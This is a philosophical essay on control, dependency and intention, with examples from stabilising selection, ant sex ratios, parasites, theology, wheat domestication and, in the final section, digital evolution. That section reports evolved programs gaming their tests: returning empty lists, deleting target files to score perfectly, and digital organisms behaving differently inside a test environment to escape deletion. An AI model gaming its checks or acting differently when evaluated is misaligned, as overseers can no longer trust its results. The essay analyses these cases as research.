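In the weak sense, which he attributed to B. F. Skinner, A controls B if changes in A are reliably reflected in changes in B. Day length, for example, controls when chrysanthemums flower. In the strong sense, A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants it to be in. A driver can have this kind of control over a car even though she can't make it fly, because flying isn't one of a car's normal states. She lacks control if she wants to turn left and the car skids straight on. Strong control comes in degrees. *Agency as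 Internal Control* points out that a minivan gives its driver less of it than a Porsche does.

Dennett also required feedback, meaning information about B that reaches A in time for A to act on it. His example was a spacecraft that has drifted out of NASA's reach. The earth still affects it by reflecting sunlight onto it, but nobody at NASA can find out what it is doing and correct it.

Dennett used this requirement against the philosopher Gregg Caruso in a 2018 debate in the online magazine Aeon. Caruso argued that factors beyond our control ultimately make us what we are. Dennett replied, as quoted in Philosophics' *Moral Responsibility* (2022), that a person's past does not control them. To do so, it would have to "monitor feedback about your behaviour" and adjust what it does in response, which is impossible because the past is over.

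The reply is correct about control, but Caruso can accept it. According to Why Evolution Is True's *Free will and moral responsibility* (2018), he allows that some behaviour may not be determined. He objects that people didn't choose the factors that formed them, which can be true even if those factors don't control anyone, just as the weather can be beyond a farmer's control without controlling the farmer.

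A person can determine an outcome without controlling it. In a deterministic world, the movements of a dice thrower's hand settle how the dice land, yet she can't make them land on six. A marksman can get the result he wants more reliably because he controls where the barrel points. But once he has fired, he can't correct the bullet's course if a gust of wind pushes it aside. If he sees where it hit and adjusts his aim, he has some control over the series of shots.

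Dennett (2019) used ballistic trajectories and remote control to make the same distinction in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*. He concluded from it that keeping one's thoughts private is a protection against people who want to turn one into a puppet, because they need to know what one is thinking.

### Three questions

To test a claim that A controls B, one can ask whether B varies with A, whether A receives feedback about B, and whether A has a preferred state for B. Weak control requires only that B varies with A.

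| Claim | Does B vary with A? | Does A receive feedback in time? | Does A have a preferred state for B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day length controls flowering | Yes | No | No |
| The thrower controls the dice | Yes | No | Yes |
| The marksman controls the bullet in flight | Yes | No | Yes |
| A fan watching on television controls the match | No | Yes | Yes |
| The driver controls the car | Yes | Yes | Yes |

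A yes to all three questions doesn't guarantee strong control. A driver on ice can see that she is sliding, want to stay on the road and turn the wheel with some effect, and still end up in the ditch.

For a thermostat, the answer to all three questions is yes only if its dial setting counts as a preference. Someone who thinks that wanting requires a mind can say instead that the householder controls the temperature with the thermostat.

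### Stabilising selection as feedback

Stabilising selection is hard to classify because it includes feedback. It favours individuals with a trait close to its optimum value over those further away on either side. Suppose the average wing length in a population of birds is 2 units above the optimum, with a variance of 1. A bird leaves fewer surviving young the further its wing length is from the optimum, following a bell-shaped curve with a squared width of 9. A bird 3 units away therefore leaves about 61 per cent as many as a bird at the optimum.

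Birds with shorter wings leave more young in this population. If we weight each parent by its number of young, the parents' average is

2 × 9 / (9 + 1) = 1.8

units above the optimum, which is 0.2 lower than before. The young inherit only part of this difference. With a heritability of 0.4, their average falls by 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.08, to 1.92. The correction is always 4 per cent of the remaining distance, so it shrinks as the average approaches the optimum. If the variance and heritability stay the same, the population covers half the distance in about seventeen generations. It would approach from below in the same way, so it shows both persistence and plasticity.

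But a system can return to a balance through feedback without having a target. *Homeostasis and Causal Control* (Weinberger, 2025) gives the example of a bath with the tap running and the drain open. If someone widens the drain, water runs out faster at first. The depth then falls, which lowers the pressure and slows the outflow until it again equals the inflow.

Weinberger argues that even the Watt governor, a textbook example of a control device, has no target inside it. The governor regulates a steam engine with two balls on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. Engineers describe this by a formula in which the correction is proportional to the error:

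steam = *k* × (target speed − actual speed) + *b*,

where *k* and *b* are constants. If a factory connects more looms, the engine needs more steam to drive them, and by this formula it can get more only if its actual speed drops. It therefore settles at a lower speed than before. The "target speed" is a convenience in the formula, and no part of the governor corresponds to it.

A car's cruise control can return the car to exactly the same speed after it starts to climb a hill. Its formula includes a further term that adds up past errors and keeps increasing the power until the error is gone. This requires the device to keep track of how far the speed has been from its target, so in Weinberger's view it has a target in a way that the governor doesn't.

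Stabilising selection resembles the governor. Suppose that mutations add 0.04 units to the birds' average wing length in every generation, and that selection removes 4 per cent of any excess over the optimum. When the average is 1 unit above the optimum, selection also removes 0.04 units, so the average stays there for as long as these conditions last. Selection does not become stronger because the error has persisted. A breeder who wanted wings of the optimum length would notice that her flock had stopped improving, and would choose the parents more strictly.

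So only the weak sense of control applies. If a change in the environment moves the optimum wing length by one unit, the average eventually moves by one unit too. In that sense we can say that the environment controls wing length, as day length controls flowering. But in this example the birds' wings don't affect the optimum, so there is no feedback from the wings to the environment. The feedback runs from one generation of birds to the next, and the optimum is just the wing length at which birds leave the most young.

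### Field theory

Gunnar Babcock and Daniel McShea, who developed field theory, explicitly adopt the weak sense of control in *Agency as Internal Control*. The surrounding fields that guide things in their theory include food gradients, sunlight and even advertising campaigns. One of their best examples is the dung beetle, which rolls its ball away from the dung pile in a straight line so that other beetles can't steal it. The beetle steers by polarised light in the sky. When researchers blocked beetles' view of the sky with small shields, the beetles could not find their way from the pile.

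Fields can also exist inside an organism. A current may carry a swimmer out to sea, or she may swim out to get away from noisy children. Both journeys are goal-directed on this theory, but she exercises agency only in the second, because her own wants guide her muscles. Babcock and McShea define agency as control of the self by the self. The more levels of internal fields a thing has, the more agency it can have.

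The first is about flightless rails on Aldabra, an atoll in the Indian Ocean. Flying rails settled there, and their descendants lost the ability to fly. The sea later covered the atoll and wiped them out. After the sea level fell, more flying rails arrived, and their descendants also became flightless. Babcock and McShea call this a goal-directed trend without agency, because the island's ecology provided the guidance. Bourrat and Barron also allow that an evolutionary trend might count as teleological without any agent pursuing a goal.

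The second colonisation is probably the closest we will get to repeating the experiment, and it supports the claim that flight depends reliably on conditions on the island, which is weak control. But the island doesn't monitor wings, and nothing in its ecology prefers short ones. Calling the trend "goal-directed" adds little, because under field theory a rock falling down a well is also slightly goal-directed. Anyone who reserves the term for organisms and machines can still accept everything else that Babcock and McShea say about the rails.

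They also attribute some agency to hurricanes. Warm, wet air rising from the sea feeds a rotating storm, and the rotation produces a calm eye surrounded by a wall of cloud. They regard the rotation as a field that directs the eye and its wall, which are both parts of the hurricane. This satisfies the weak sense of control, but the influence runs both ways, since heat released in the eye wall helps drive the rotation. The hurricane also has no preferred state that it steers itself towards. When it weakens over land, it doesn't turn back towards warm water.

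Their most surprising claim is that a bacterium has *more* agency outside a food gradient than inside one. Food partly directs the bacterium's movement inside the gradient, while only its internal mechanisms direct it outside, where it will eventually starve. They also say a beetle has more agency when it can't see the sky. They welcome this result, since they think organisms thrive by giving up some agency to their surroundings.

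The three questions lead to the opposite answer. In a gradient, swimming changes the food concentration the bacterium senses, and it uses this feedback to reach the food. In uniform water its motor still runs, but it senses no change, so it can't steer. Dennett's view is closer to this answer. In the summary of his *Nijmegen Lectures October 2018*, he says that the simple autonomy of bacteria, oak trees and ants requires sensitivity to what their surroundings offer them.

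Babcock and McShea seem to be measuring independence. A blindfolded driver is more independent of the road than other drivers, but has less control of the car. Their earlier paper, *Resolving teleology's false dilemma* (2023), describes this better as freedom from a field. In it, they say that a passenger knocked sideways on a bus is to that extent free from the bus, and they admit that people don't usually mean this by freedom.

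The two works also conflict over control. The earlier one denies that a field exhibits "anything akin to control", because a passing animal can push a sunflower away from the sun. The later one says that external fields completely control a falling rock. Both statements are defensible if the first is about strong control and the second about weak control. But a theory that defines agency as control needs to use one sense consistently. This theory chooses the weak sense, under which hurricanes count as agents.

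### Who controls an ant colony?

Biologists have argued since the 1970s about whether queens or workers control how an ant colony divides its investment between young queens and males. Queens and workers favour different ratios because of how ants inherit genes. Females develop from fertilised eggs and have two sets of chromosomes, while males develop from unfertilised eggs and have only one set, from their mother.

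A queen passes half of her genes to each son and each daughter. Her worker daughters, however, are more closely related to their sisters than to their brothers. Half of a worker's genes come from her father, who has only one set to give, so if the queen mated once, every sister carries all of those genes. A sister also carries, on average, half of the genes the worker got from their mother, so her relatedness to the worker is 1/2 + 1/4, or 3/4. A brother has no father and carries, on average, only half of the worker's maternal genes, so his relatedness is 1/4.

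As in Fisher's model of the sex ratio, the value of each sex depends on how scarce it is. Suppose first that all colonies invest equally in young queens and males, so that a gram of either yields the same number of offspring. The old queen gains 1/2 from a gram of either, so selection does not favour queens that change the ratio. Workers gain 3/4 from a gram of young queens and only 1/4 from a gram of males, so selection favours workers that rear more young queens.

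Now suppose that colonies spend three times as much on queens as on males. Males are scarcer, so a gram of males yields three times as many offspring as a gram of queens. A worker therefore gains as much from a gram of males (3 × 1/4) as from a gram of queens (1 × 3/4), but the old queen would gain three times as much from the males. Old queens therefore favour a ratio of 1 to 1, and workers favour 3 to 1. If each queen mates with two males who father equal numbers of daughters, the average relatedness between sisters is 1/2 and the workers' preferred ratio falls to 2 to 1.

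In 1976, Robert Trivers and Hope Hare tested whether the queen or the workers control how much an ant colony invests in each sex. They used the dry weight of males and young queens to estimate investment in 21 ant species, and found an average ratio close to 3 to 1 in favour of females. In slave-making ants, captured workers of another species rear the brood. They are unrelated to it and gain nothing from favouring either sex. The ratio there was close to 1 to 1, as expected if nobody opposed the queen. Trivers and Hare concluded that workers usually control the investment.

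Richard Alexander and Paul Sherman objected in 1977 that the ratios varied a great deal between species, and that competition between brothers for mates could also explain a surplus of females. Such competition partly wastes extra sons, so the queen herself should favour daughters. In 1989, Jacobus Boomsma showed that dry weight overstates the energy needed to rear young queens, because they carry a lot of fat and use less energy for their weight than males do. He proposed raising the ratio of weights to the power 0.7. By this estimate, a queen that weighs eight times as much as a male takes only about 4.3 times as much energy to rear. A colony that rears three queens for every eight males then has a ratio of 3 to 1 by weight, but only about 1.6 to 1 by energy.

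With this correction, Andrew Bourke and Nigel Franks reported in 1995 that 40 species with one queen per colony invested an average of 63 per cent in females. This falls between the 50 per cent that queens favour and the 75 per cent that workers favour when the queen mates only once. The average shows a bias towards females, but it can't show whether queens or workers produced that bias.

Experiments and comparisons within a species are more informative. Liselotte Sundström, Michel Chapuisat and Laurent Keller (1996) compared colonies of the wood ant *Formica exsecta* whose queen had mated once with colonies whose queen had mated several times. The proportion of male eggs was similar in both, but by the pupal stage males were much scarcer in the colonies with singly mated queens, where workers gain most from rearing sisters. The workers had evidently eliminated some of their brothers. This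 is good evidence of strong control, at least if "preferred state" can mean the state that selection has shaped the workers to bring about. They handle the brood, respond to what they find and change the result in the direction that benefits them, and they don't need to calculate relatedness to do so.

In fire ants the queen has more influence. Luc Passera and colleagues (2001) swapped queens between colonies that reared mostly males and colonies that reared mostly females. Each colony's sex ratio then shifted towards that of its new queen's original colony. A queen can limit the number of female eggs, and workers can't turn a male egg into a female. The experiment shows that the sex ratio varies with the queen, but not that she monitors the brood and corrects the ratio.

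A related dispute is about the chemicals on a queen insect's body that stop workers from laying eggs. Biologists used to say that the queen controlled her workers with these chemicals. In *The role of queen pheromones in social insects: queen control or queen signal?* (1993), Laurent Keller and Peter Nonacs replied that nobody had conclusively shown such control and that it was unlikely to evolve. If the chemical made workers act against their own interests, selection would favour workers who ignored it. Queens would then need a new chemical, and so on. Keller and Nonacs thought it more likely that the chemical signals the presence of a fertile queen, and that workers respond because helping her then passes on more of their genes than laying eggs would.

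Workers should start to lay eggs when their queen is removed whether her chemicals control them or act as a signal, so removing her can't show which is right. The history of the chemicals is better evidence. In 2014, Annette Van Oystaeyen and colleagues gave synthetic versions of similar waxy compounds to queenless workers of an ant, a wasp and a bumblebee, and found that they suppressed egg-laying in all three. They argued that queens had used compounds of this kind for well over a hundred million years. If queens were controlling workers, an arms race between them should have changed the compounds more. Another team found no effect in a different bumblebee, so the pattern may not hold for all social insects, but overall the evidence favours a signal. If so, worker fertility depends on the queen's chemistry in the weak sense, while the workers' own evolved responses determine how they react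 to it.

### When a parasite changes its host

Claims that parasites control their hosts raise a further problem, because an infected animal may behave strangely just because it is ill. In 1995, the parasitologist Robert Poulin proposed four criteria for deciding whether a changed behaviour is an adaptation:

- It is complex.
- It fits its supposed purpose too well to be an accident.
- It has evolved independently in several lineages under similar conditions.
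- It increases the fitness of the parasite or the host.

The last criterion mentions the host because a change that looks like the parasite's doing may be the host's defence. For example, bumblebees with fly larvae inside them often stay out in the cold overnight. Christine Müller and Paul Schmid-Hempel (1993) found that the cold slows the larvae's development and lets the bees live longer.

One of the better examples of a parasite manipulating its host is a fluke that infects California killifish and can mature only inside a bird. Kevin Lafferty and Kimo Morris (1996) found that infected fish surfaced, flashed their sides and made other conspicuous movements about four times as often as uninfected ones. They then kept both kinds in pens in the fish's natural habitat, one open to birds and another covered with netting. In the open pen, birds ate infected fish 10 to 30 times as often as uninfected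 ones.

This is strong evidence on Poulin's fourth criterion, and "the fluke manipulates the fish" is acceptable if it means that flukes have this effect because the same effect got earlier flukes into birds. But it isn't evidence of strong control, because nothing in the experiment suggests that the flukes, which form cysts on the fish's brain, detect how the fish is swimming and adjust their influence. Selection improved their effect over many generations, without anyone intending it.

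Early reports may also have exaggerated such effects. Poulin (2000) examined 137 published comparisons between infected and uninfected animals and found that later ones tended to report smaller effects. This decline was very strong for parasites that need a predator to eat their host, which are the ones expected to benefit from manipulation, and absent for the others. He found a similar decline in 14 estimates of how much infection increased the parasite's chance of reaching its next host. The likely explanation is that researchers published the most striking cases first and undramatic results became easier to publish later, since parasites presumably didn't become weaker over a few decades.

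The language can also exaggerate. Jean-François Doherty (2020) complained that metaphors from science fiction had become more common in papers on the subject, and that some readers now took them as fact. Hairworms, for example, grow inside crickets but have to reach water to breed, and popular accounts say that they drive crickets to drown themselves. Frédéric Thomas and colleagues (2002) found no good evidence that infected crickets could find water from far away. The crickets wandered erratically until they happened to come near water, and then jumped in. A worm therefore needs only to make its host restless and, later, willing to enter water. It doesn't have to steer the cricket to a pond.

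## Testing a claim of dependency

Claims of dependency need their own test because one thing can depend on another whether or not it controls it. A hairworm can't grow without its cricket host, though it doesn't steer the cricket to a pond. To test whether A depends on B, one removes B, in fact or in imagination, and sees whether A fails. If it does, one can ask how badly, and whether something else could replace B. Neither A nor B needs a mind for this test to apply, as when a flame depends on oxygen.

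Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, describe an unplanned removal. At the beginning of the Natufian period, about 15,000 years ago, people in the eastern Mediterranean moved to more permanent settlements, and house mice displaced Macedonian mice there. When people became more mobile again, the change reversed. The house mice seem to have depended on settled people, who presumably did not want to keep them.

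Replacements can hide a dependency. If a village has two wells, closing either one does little harm, but the villagers still need a well. Some gourds and squashes had adapted to ground that large Ice Age animals disturbed. The plants depended on the disturbance, whatever caused it, so they survived when those animals disappeared and people disturbed the ground instead.

Dependency also comes in degrees. Suppose that 100 animals of one population leave 130 in the next generation if they live near farms and 110 if they don't. In another population the figures are 110 and 90. Without the farms, both populations would have 20 fewer animals in the first generation, but only the second would keep shrinking, to about 35 per cent of its size after ten generations, and eventually die out. Polecats show something like this contrast. Most of those that hunt around farms and rubbish dumps could manage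 without them, but in the coldest parts of their range polecats need warm buildings to survive the winter.

Two things can depend on each other, as fig trees and the wasps that pollinate them do, or only one can depend on the other. Some of Lord and colleagues' cases show that we can't tell from either pattern which one controls the other.

| Population | Do people control its breeding? | Does it need human surroundings to survive? |
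|---|---|---|
| Maize | Yes | Yes |
| Foxes on fur farms | Yes | No, since escaped foxes can thrive in the wild |
| Most dogs | No | Yes |
| Bed bugs | No | Probably |

### Needing a maker once or at every moment

"A depends on B" can mean that A would never have existed without B, or that A would cease to exist if B went away. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the other. A building depends on its architect only in the first sense, since it can stand for centuries after her death. A patient on a ventilator depends on the machine only in the second, because it keeps her alive but had nothing to do with her birth.

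Classical theism holds that created things depend on God both to begin existing and to continue existing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creation and Conservation* calls the second claim the conservation thesis. Thomas Aquinas compared created things to light in the air, which lasts only as long as the sun shines. He contrasted them with a house, which outlasts its builder because of the materials it is made of. Deists reject the conservation thesis and think that God made the world but that it has needed no divine help since. Nobody can test the thesis by suspending God's activity, so the case for it rests on scripture and argument.

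René Descartes argued that the parts of time do not depend on one another. Our existence now doesn't guarantee that we will exist a moment later, so something must keep us in existence, and he thought we plainly lack the power to do it ourselves. Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century American theologian, similarly argued that the moon's existence a moment ago cannot cause its existence now, because nothing can act at a time when it does not exist.

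Both arguments assume that continuing to exist requires a cause. A critic can answer that things go on existing unless something destroys them, much as a moving body keeps moving unless a force acts on it. Philosophers call this existential inertia. Jonathan Kvanvig and Hugh McCann argued in 1988 that the laws of physics don't support this view, because they only describe how things behave while they exist. They added that a power to keep oneself in existence would have to produce its effect after its exercise was over. No chain of events could link the exercise to the later effect, because the chain would need the same power to continue.

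Descartes's point about time is a serious argument against a *power* of self-preservation, but a defender of inertia need not believe in one. She can say that persisting doesn't have to be brought about, either by the thing itself or by anything else. The two sides disagree over whether continued existence needs a cause at all, and Descartes's point doesn't settle that.

Many who accept the conservation thesis also hold that conserving a thing is the same act as creating it. Francisco Suárez, a Spanish philosopher writing in the 1590s, argued that a separate act of conserving would be superfluous, because it would have to last as long as the creature did, and the act of creating could last just as long. He also concluded that God preserves a creature by producing it from nothing throughout its existence, rather than by acting on something that already exists.

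One objection to continuous creation is that it seems to leave created things unable to cause anything. If nothing can have an effect at a later time, as Edwards held, then a fire cannot heat water a moment later, and God must heat it. The view that God is the only real cause is called occasionalism, and Aquinas and Suárez both rejected it. Philip Quinn argued that continuous creation doesn't imply occasionalism, because God may provide the water while a lit match provides the heat. Andrew Pavelich replied that at the first moment of a universe only God could have determined how things were moving, and that if God creates everything afresh at each moment, every moment is like the first. Quinn's side, unlike Edwards, can answer that later moments follow earlier ones, so things that existed earlier can still affect what happens later.

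William Lane Craig raises another objection when he asks whether a God who creates a thing anew at every instant makes the same thing each time or a series of lookalikes. Quinn replies that a thing can begin to exist only once but may be created more than once. But many philosophers think that a thing persists only if its later existence depends partly on its earlier existence. If they are right, something that depended on God alone for each moment of its existence would not last beyond a moment, and God would have nothing to conserve. This objection is weaker against Aquinas, because he thought that God preserves some creatures by means of others.

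The conservation thesis alone doesn't imply that God controls everything creatures do. If someone uses a match to heat water, the thesis implies that the match would not exist without God. The further claim that God alone heats the water requires occasionalism.

### What makes a species domestic

Darwin showed that people can control how animals breed without intending to change them. People usually think of domestication as taking control of other species on purpose, and in the later nineteenth century its defining criterion was reproduction under human control, according to *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection” and their significance*. Darwin called selection "methodical" when a breeder tries to modify a breed towards a standard she has in mind, and "unconscious" when people keep their best animals without any thought of altering the breed. His example of unconscious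 selection was two flocks of Leicester sheep, which their owners, Mr Buckley and Mr Burgess, had bred purely from the same original stock for more than fifty years. Nobody suspected either man of introducing other blood, yet the flocks had come to look like different varieties. The owners had meant to choose good sheep and had not intended this difference.

David Rindos, in *The Origins of Agriculture* (1984), thought that domestication could begin without even this much choice. People who eat a plant also scatter its seeds and clear the ground around it. Plants that do well under this treatment become more common, so people eat more of them, and the relationship grows closer over many generations. Rindos compared it to the relationship between some ants and the fungi they cultivate. The ants show that farming can evolve without foresight, but human farmers may still have had some, since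 people can plan and ants, as far as anyone knows, cannot.

The archaeologist Melinda Zeder gave intention a larger role in her 2015 definition of domestication. She describes a relationship, sustained over generations, in which one organism gains significant influence over the reproduction and care of another in order to secure a more predictable supply of some resource. The other organism also benefits, doing better than its relatives outside the relationship. *What is domestication?* (Purugganan, 2022) similarly describes one species controlling the fitness of another to gain resources or services, and explicitly includes insects. In such definitions, "in order to" may be literally true of a shepherd, but it is shorthand for what selection has favoured when applied to an ant.

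Lord and colleagues object to defining domestication by control, intention or mutual benefit. They report that between 76 and 83 per cent of dogs live outside direct human control. Red junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, came to human settlements because dry rice farming attracted them, and more than 500 years passed before people regularly ate chickens. Mutual benefit is hard to establish because it requires adding up every effect on both species. Farming gave people more food but also worse teeth and, most likely, measles, which seems to have come from a cattle virus.

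One proposed test of dependency is whether a population could survive without the surroundings that people create. Under this proposal, domestication is evolution in response to those surroundings, and a population is domestic if it could not sustain itself anywhere else. Populations fall into five categories, from those that thrive only where people disturb nothing to those that require continual human disturbance, and only the last category is domestic. It includes house cats in Europe and Asia. In a study of a Mediterranean forest with scattered farms, cameras recorded for 4,000 nights and photographed cats only at farms still in use. Horses are not domestic by this test, because wild-living populations sustain themselves without people.

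Kohl (2025), in *Domestication is adaptive evolution in response to human use*, accepts that domestication needs no intention but rejects the definition because a population could meet it without evolving. If people felled every hollow tree where wild bees could nest, the bees would depend on human structures, though their genes had not changed. Conversely, cats that people took to Australia now sustain themselves far from any house. Kohl prefers the older, Darwinian idea that a domesticated population serves some human use and evolves to serve it better.

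Kohl's objection is sound if "domestication" names a kind of evolution. It doesn't undermine the removal test as a test of dependency, because dependency can change when only the surroundings do. The new definition also leaves out some of the most dependent animals. Broiler chickens reproduce poorly without carefully managed feeding, and Lord and colleagues leave such populations off their scale because they no longer sustain themselves. Kohl calls this requirement arbitrary and points out that it is hard to say how much human help a population can receive and still count as self-sustaining.

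In *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*, Spengler and colleagues (2025) want a definition of domestication free of preconceived ideas. *Unravelling domestication* describes their definition as covering any organism whose evolution people have significantly altered, including rats and the birds that visit garden feeders. They also want biologists to say that mice evolved domestication traits, rather than that ancient people "domesticated mice". This wording is better for mice, but for the tame silver foxes it would leave out that researchers bred them for tameness on purpose.

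### How fast farmers could have changed wheat

Wheat offers a rare chance to test a claim about what ancient farmers intended. Domestic wheat clearly depends on people to plant it. When an ear of wild wheat ripens, its central stalk breaks up and the spikelets, which hold the grain, drop off. They are shaped like barbed arrows and work their way into the soil. In domestic wheat, the ear stays whole until someone threshes it, and the spikelets cannot plant themselves. Outside a field, birds, rodents and ants soon eat them. People in the Near East often spill grain beside tracks and threshing floors, yet domestic cereals have not established themselves in the wild there.

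Hillman and Davies, in *Proporcions de domesticació mesurables en blats i ordis silvestres en conreus primitius*, estimated how quickly wheat could have come to depend on people to sow it. In 1974 they harvested wild einkorn, a primitive wheat, in Turkey and counted the spikelets they gathered and lost. When they cut the plants with a sickle or pulled them up, they gathered between 40 and 45 per cent of the spikelets, because many had already dropped or fell during the harvest. They gathered nearly all the spikelets of the domestic wheat they used as a stand-in for tough-eared mutants, so these methods favoured tough ears. Knocking the ears into a basket favoured brittle ones, since most tough ears stayed on the plant.

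Suppose farmers harvest with a sickle and sow new ground each year with seed from the last new field. All the spikelets on tough ears reach the seed store, compared with about 40 per cent of those on wild-type ears. The ratio of tough to wild-type plants therefore grows 2.5 times each year. If it starts at one in a million, tough-eared plants make up about 1 per cent of the crop after ten years and 99 per cent after twenty. If farmers harvest a greener crop and save 90 per cent of the wild-type spikelets, reaching 99 per cent takes about 175 years. Hillman and Davies's computer model, which also allowed for some cross-pollination, gave similar results.

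The measurements were rough. Two attempts to repeat them in Cardiff failed, one because of drought followed by a wet summer and the other because the wild wheat was sown too late and produced no ears. Hillman and Davies thought the slower rates might be more realistic.

None of these rates depends on anyone wanting tough ears. Perhaps one plant in two to four million was a mutant, so early farmers could hardly have noticed the mutants, especially as einkorn ripens unevenly and an intact ear looks like an unripe one. Hillman and Davies thought deliberate selection became possible only once mutants made up about 1 to 5 per cent of the crop. Farmers could then have sown them separately and had enough seed for all their fields within three or four years.

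The archaeological record shows a much slower change, which took about 3,000 years in wheat and barley. Archaeologists can trace it in charred remains because a spikelet that dropped naturally has a smooth scar, while one that broke off in threshing has a jagged one. If tough-eared plants rose steadily from 5 to 95 per cent of the crop over that period, their advantage was only about 0.2 per cent a year, compared with 60 per cent in the sickle experiment. The advantage may have been this small because farmers left fields fallow, varied their methods or topped up their seed from wild stands. Kislev, Weiss and Hartmann, in *Impetus for sowing and the beginning of agriculture*, propose that people gathered fallen grain from the ground, which also would not have favoured tough ears.

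Shahal Abbo and Avi Gopher reject the slow account. They hold that people domesticated the Near Eastern crops quickly and knowingly, and that much of the gradual change came afterwards. Fuller, Denham and colleagues defend the slow account against them in *Progress in domestication research*.

Even a change within twenty years would not show that anybody wanted tough ears, because the twenty-year estimate assumes no planning. Slow change is evidence against only one kind of planning, in which farmers noticed tough ears, wanted more of them and kept their seed apart. Farmers who did this would have succeeded within a few years, so most farmers probably did not do it for most of the 3,000 years, though regional averages could hide a few villages that did.

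The gap is compatible with farmers having intentions. They meant to sow, reap and eat, and they chose their tools for reasons. Hillman and Davies point out that knocking ears into a basket yields the most grain per hour, but a sickle yields about as much per hectare and also provides straw for fuel and mud bricks. A farmer who used a sickle because she needed straw was favouring tough ears, whether or not she knew it.

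### Did wheat domesticate people?

The historian Yuval Noah Harari writes that plants like wheat, rice and potatoes "domesticated Homo sapiens, rather than vice versa" (quoted in Salon, 2022). This statement combines several claims.

Harari's claim that wheat domesticated people has a good deal of truth in it if "domesticated" means "made dependent". Without staple crops, most people now alive would starve. But people depend on wheat less strictly than wheat depends on people. If wheat disappeared, farmers could in time grow more rice, maize or potatoes, whereas no other animal would thresh and sow wheat in our place. Harari's complaint that farming brought harder work and a worse diet doesn't count against the dependency, since people can depend on things that harm them.

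If domestication means evolutionary change, the evidence is weaker. Some human populations have extra copies of a gene for digesting starch, which could be an adaptation to farming, but other research dates the selection for them to hundreds of thousands of years before farming. Adults' ability to digest milk is a better example of people evolving in response to farming, but it involves cattle and camels rather than wheat. Lord and colleagues' definition excludes people because it applies only to other species in surroundings that people create. *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution* points out that one could count people as domesticated if domestication doesn't require artificial selection. But people would then have adapted to conditions that their own activities created, with wheat only one part of them.

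Making "wheat" the subject of an active verb suggests that wheat did something to people for its own ends. In *Sapiens*, Harari asks readers to take wheat's viewpoint and judges its success by how widely it has survived and reproduced. That is acceptable shorthand for saying that wheat with traits that suited farmers left more descendants. But Harari also writes that wheat manipulated people and calls the Agricultural Revolution history's biggest fraud. Fraud requires an intent to deceive, and nobody has shown that wheat, or anyone else, meant to lure people into farming.

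"Rather than vice versa" is the least defensible part, because people's need for wheat does not make wheat any less dependent on them. The phrase would not be justified even if domesticating a species required a plan. Early farmers may well have had no plan to change wheat, but wheat had no plan to change people either, so neither would have domesticated the other.

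## Deciding what a creator intended when the creation evolved or was trained

The farmer with the sickle favoured tough ears, but she may have intended only to get straw. In *Intention*, first published in 1957, the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued that an act has many true descriptions, and that a person can do it intentionally under one and unintentionally under another. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* gives the example of Oedipus, who intentionally struck a man and, with the same blow, unintentionally struck his own father. So when we ask whether a maker intended her creation, we need to say under which description. She may have intended to build a machine that flies but not one that explodes, even if the same machine does both.

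### Intended and foreseen results

In Anscombe's best-known example, a man pumps water into the tank of a house after someone has poisoned the source. He moves his arm to work the pump, and works the pump to fill the tank. If he is in the plot, he fills the tank to poison the people in the house. Anscombe then imagines a man who knows about the poison but says he didn't care and was only doing his job. If he is telling the truth, the poisoning is no part of his reason for pumping, so on her account he doesn't poison anyone intentionally. But she denied that people can settle what they intend just by announcing it.

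One test of whether a result was intended is whether the plan would fail without it. If everyone in the house drinks beer that day, the plotter has failed, but the workman has still done his job. He foresaw the poisoning without intending it, which hardly excuses him. Jeremy Bentham called such results "obliquely" intentional, and some lawyers count a result as intentional if the agent was practically certain of it. A person may also fail to foresee a result that she should have foreseen. If someone throws a baseball and breaks a window, the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention* points out, we want to know whether she knew or ought to have known what would happen.

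Someone who makes a thing by selection may know only a general description of it. Suppose a village show gives a prize for the heaviest marrow, and one grower wins by secretly pumping his full of water. The judges intended to give the prize to the heaviest marrow, but they didn't intend to give it to a waterlogged one, even though these were the same marrow. Someone who sets up a selection process is often in the same position, because she chooses the criterion without choosing the particular thing that meets it.

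### What programmers intended in digital evolution

Researchers in digital evolution run selection on computers. Usually, a program copies candidate designs with random changes, scores each copy with a formula called a fitness function, and copies the best scorers again. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts of results that surprised the researchers.

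Peter Krcah wanted to evolve simulated creatures that could jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but also some tall towers that scored well by standing still. Krcah then scored the height reached by whichever block had started nearest the ground. Some very tall creatures now did almost ten times as well as before. Each had a long thin pole with a few large blocks on top as a head. At the start of the test, they kicked the foot of the pole off the ground, fell head first and swung the foot into the air.

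Krcah intended the program to keep whatever scored highest, and it did. But he wanted high scores only as a way to get jumpers, so the poles, which toppled rather than jumped, were a failure by his own standard. His behaviour confirms this, because he had already rewritten the score once to get rid of the towers, and he would have had no reason to do that if he only wanted high scores.

Programmers have also used digital evolution to repair faulty software. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried a system called GenProg on a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which contains no numbers out of order. In other experiments, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched a target stored in a file. One evolved program deleted the target files,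 after which it and all its competitors received perfect scores. The researchers intended the programs to pass the tests, but only as a way to get software that worked.

In the third case, which is less like a breeder's mistake, Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms, programs that copy themselves, evolve to withstand harmful mutations. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. At each mutation the system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Speeds stayed level for a while and then rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and organisms had evolved that stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs. Ofria then made the test inputs vary as they did outside the test. Organisms then evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that speed up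 copying. One that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could copy itself faster afterwards.

Lehman and colleagues say that the organisms were "playing dead", which is acceptable shorthand for mutants that happened to stop at the right moment and so escaped deletion. None of them needed to know that there was a test. Ofria neither intended nor foresaw the first evasion. By the second, he had reason to expect that some evasion might evolve, but not that particular one.

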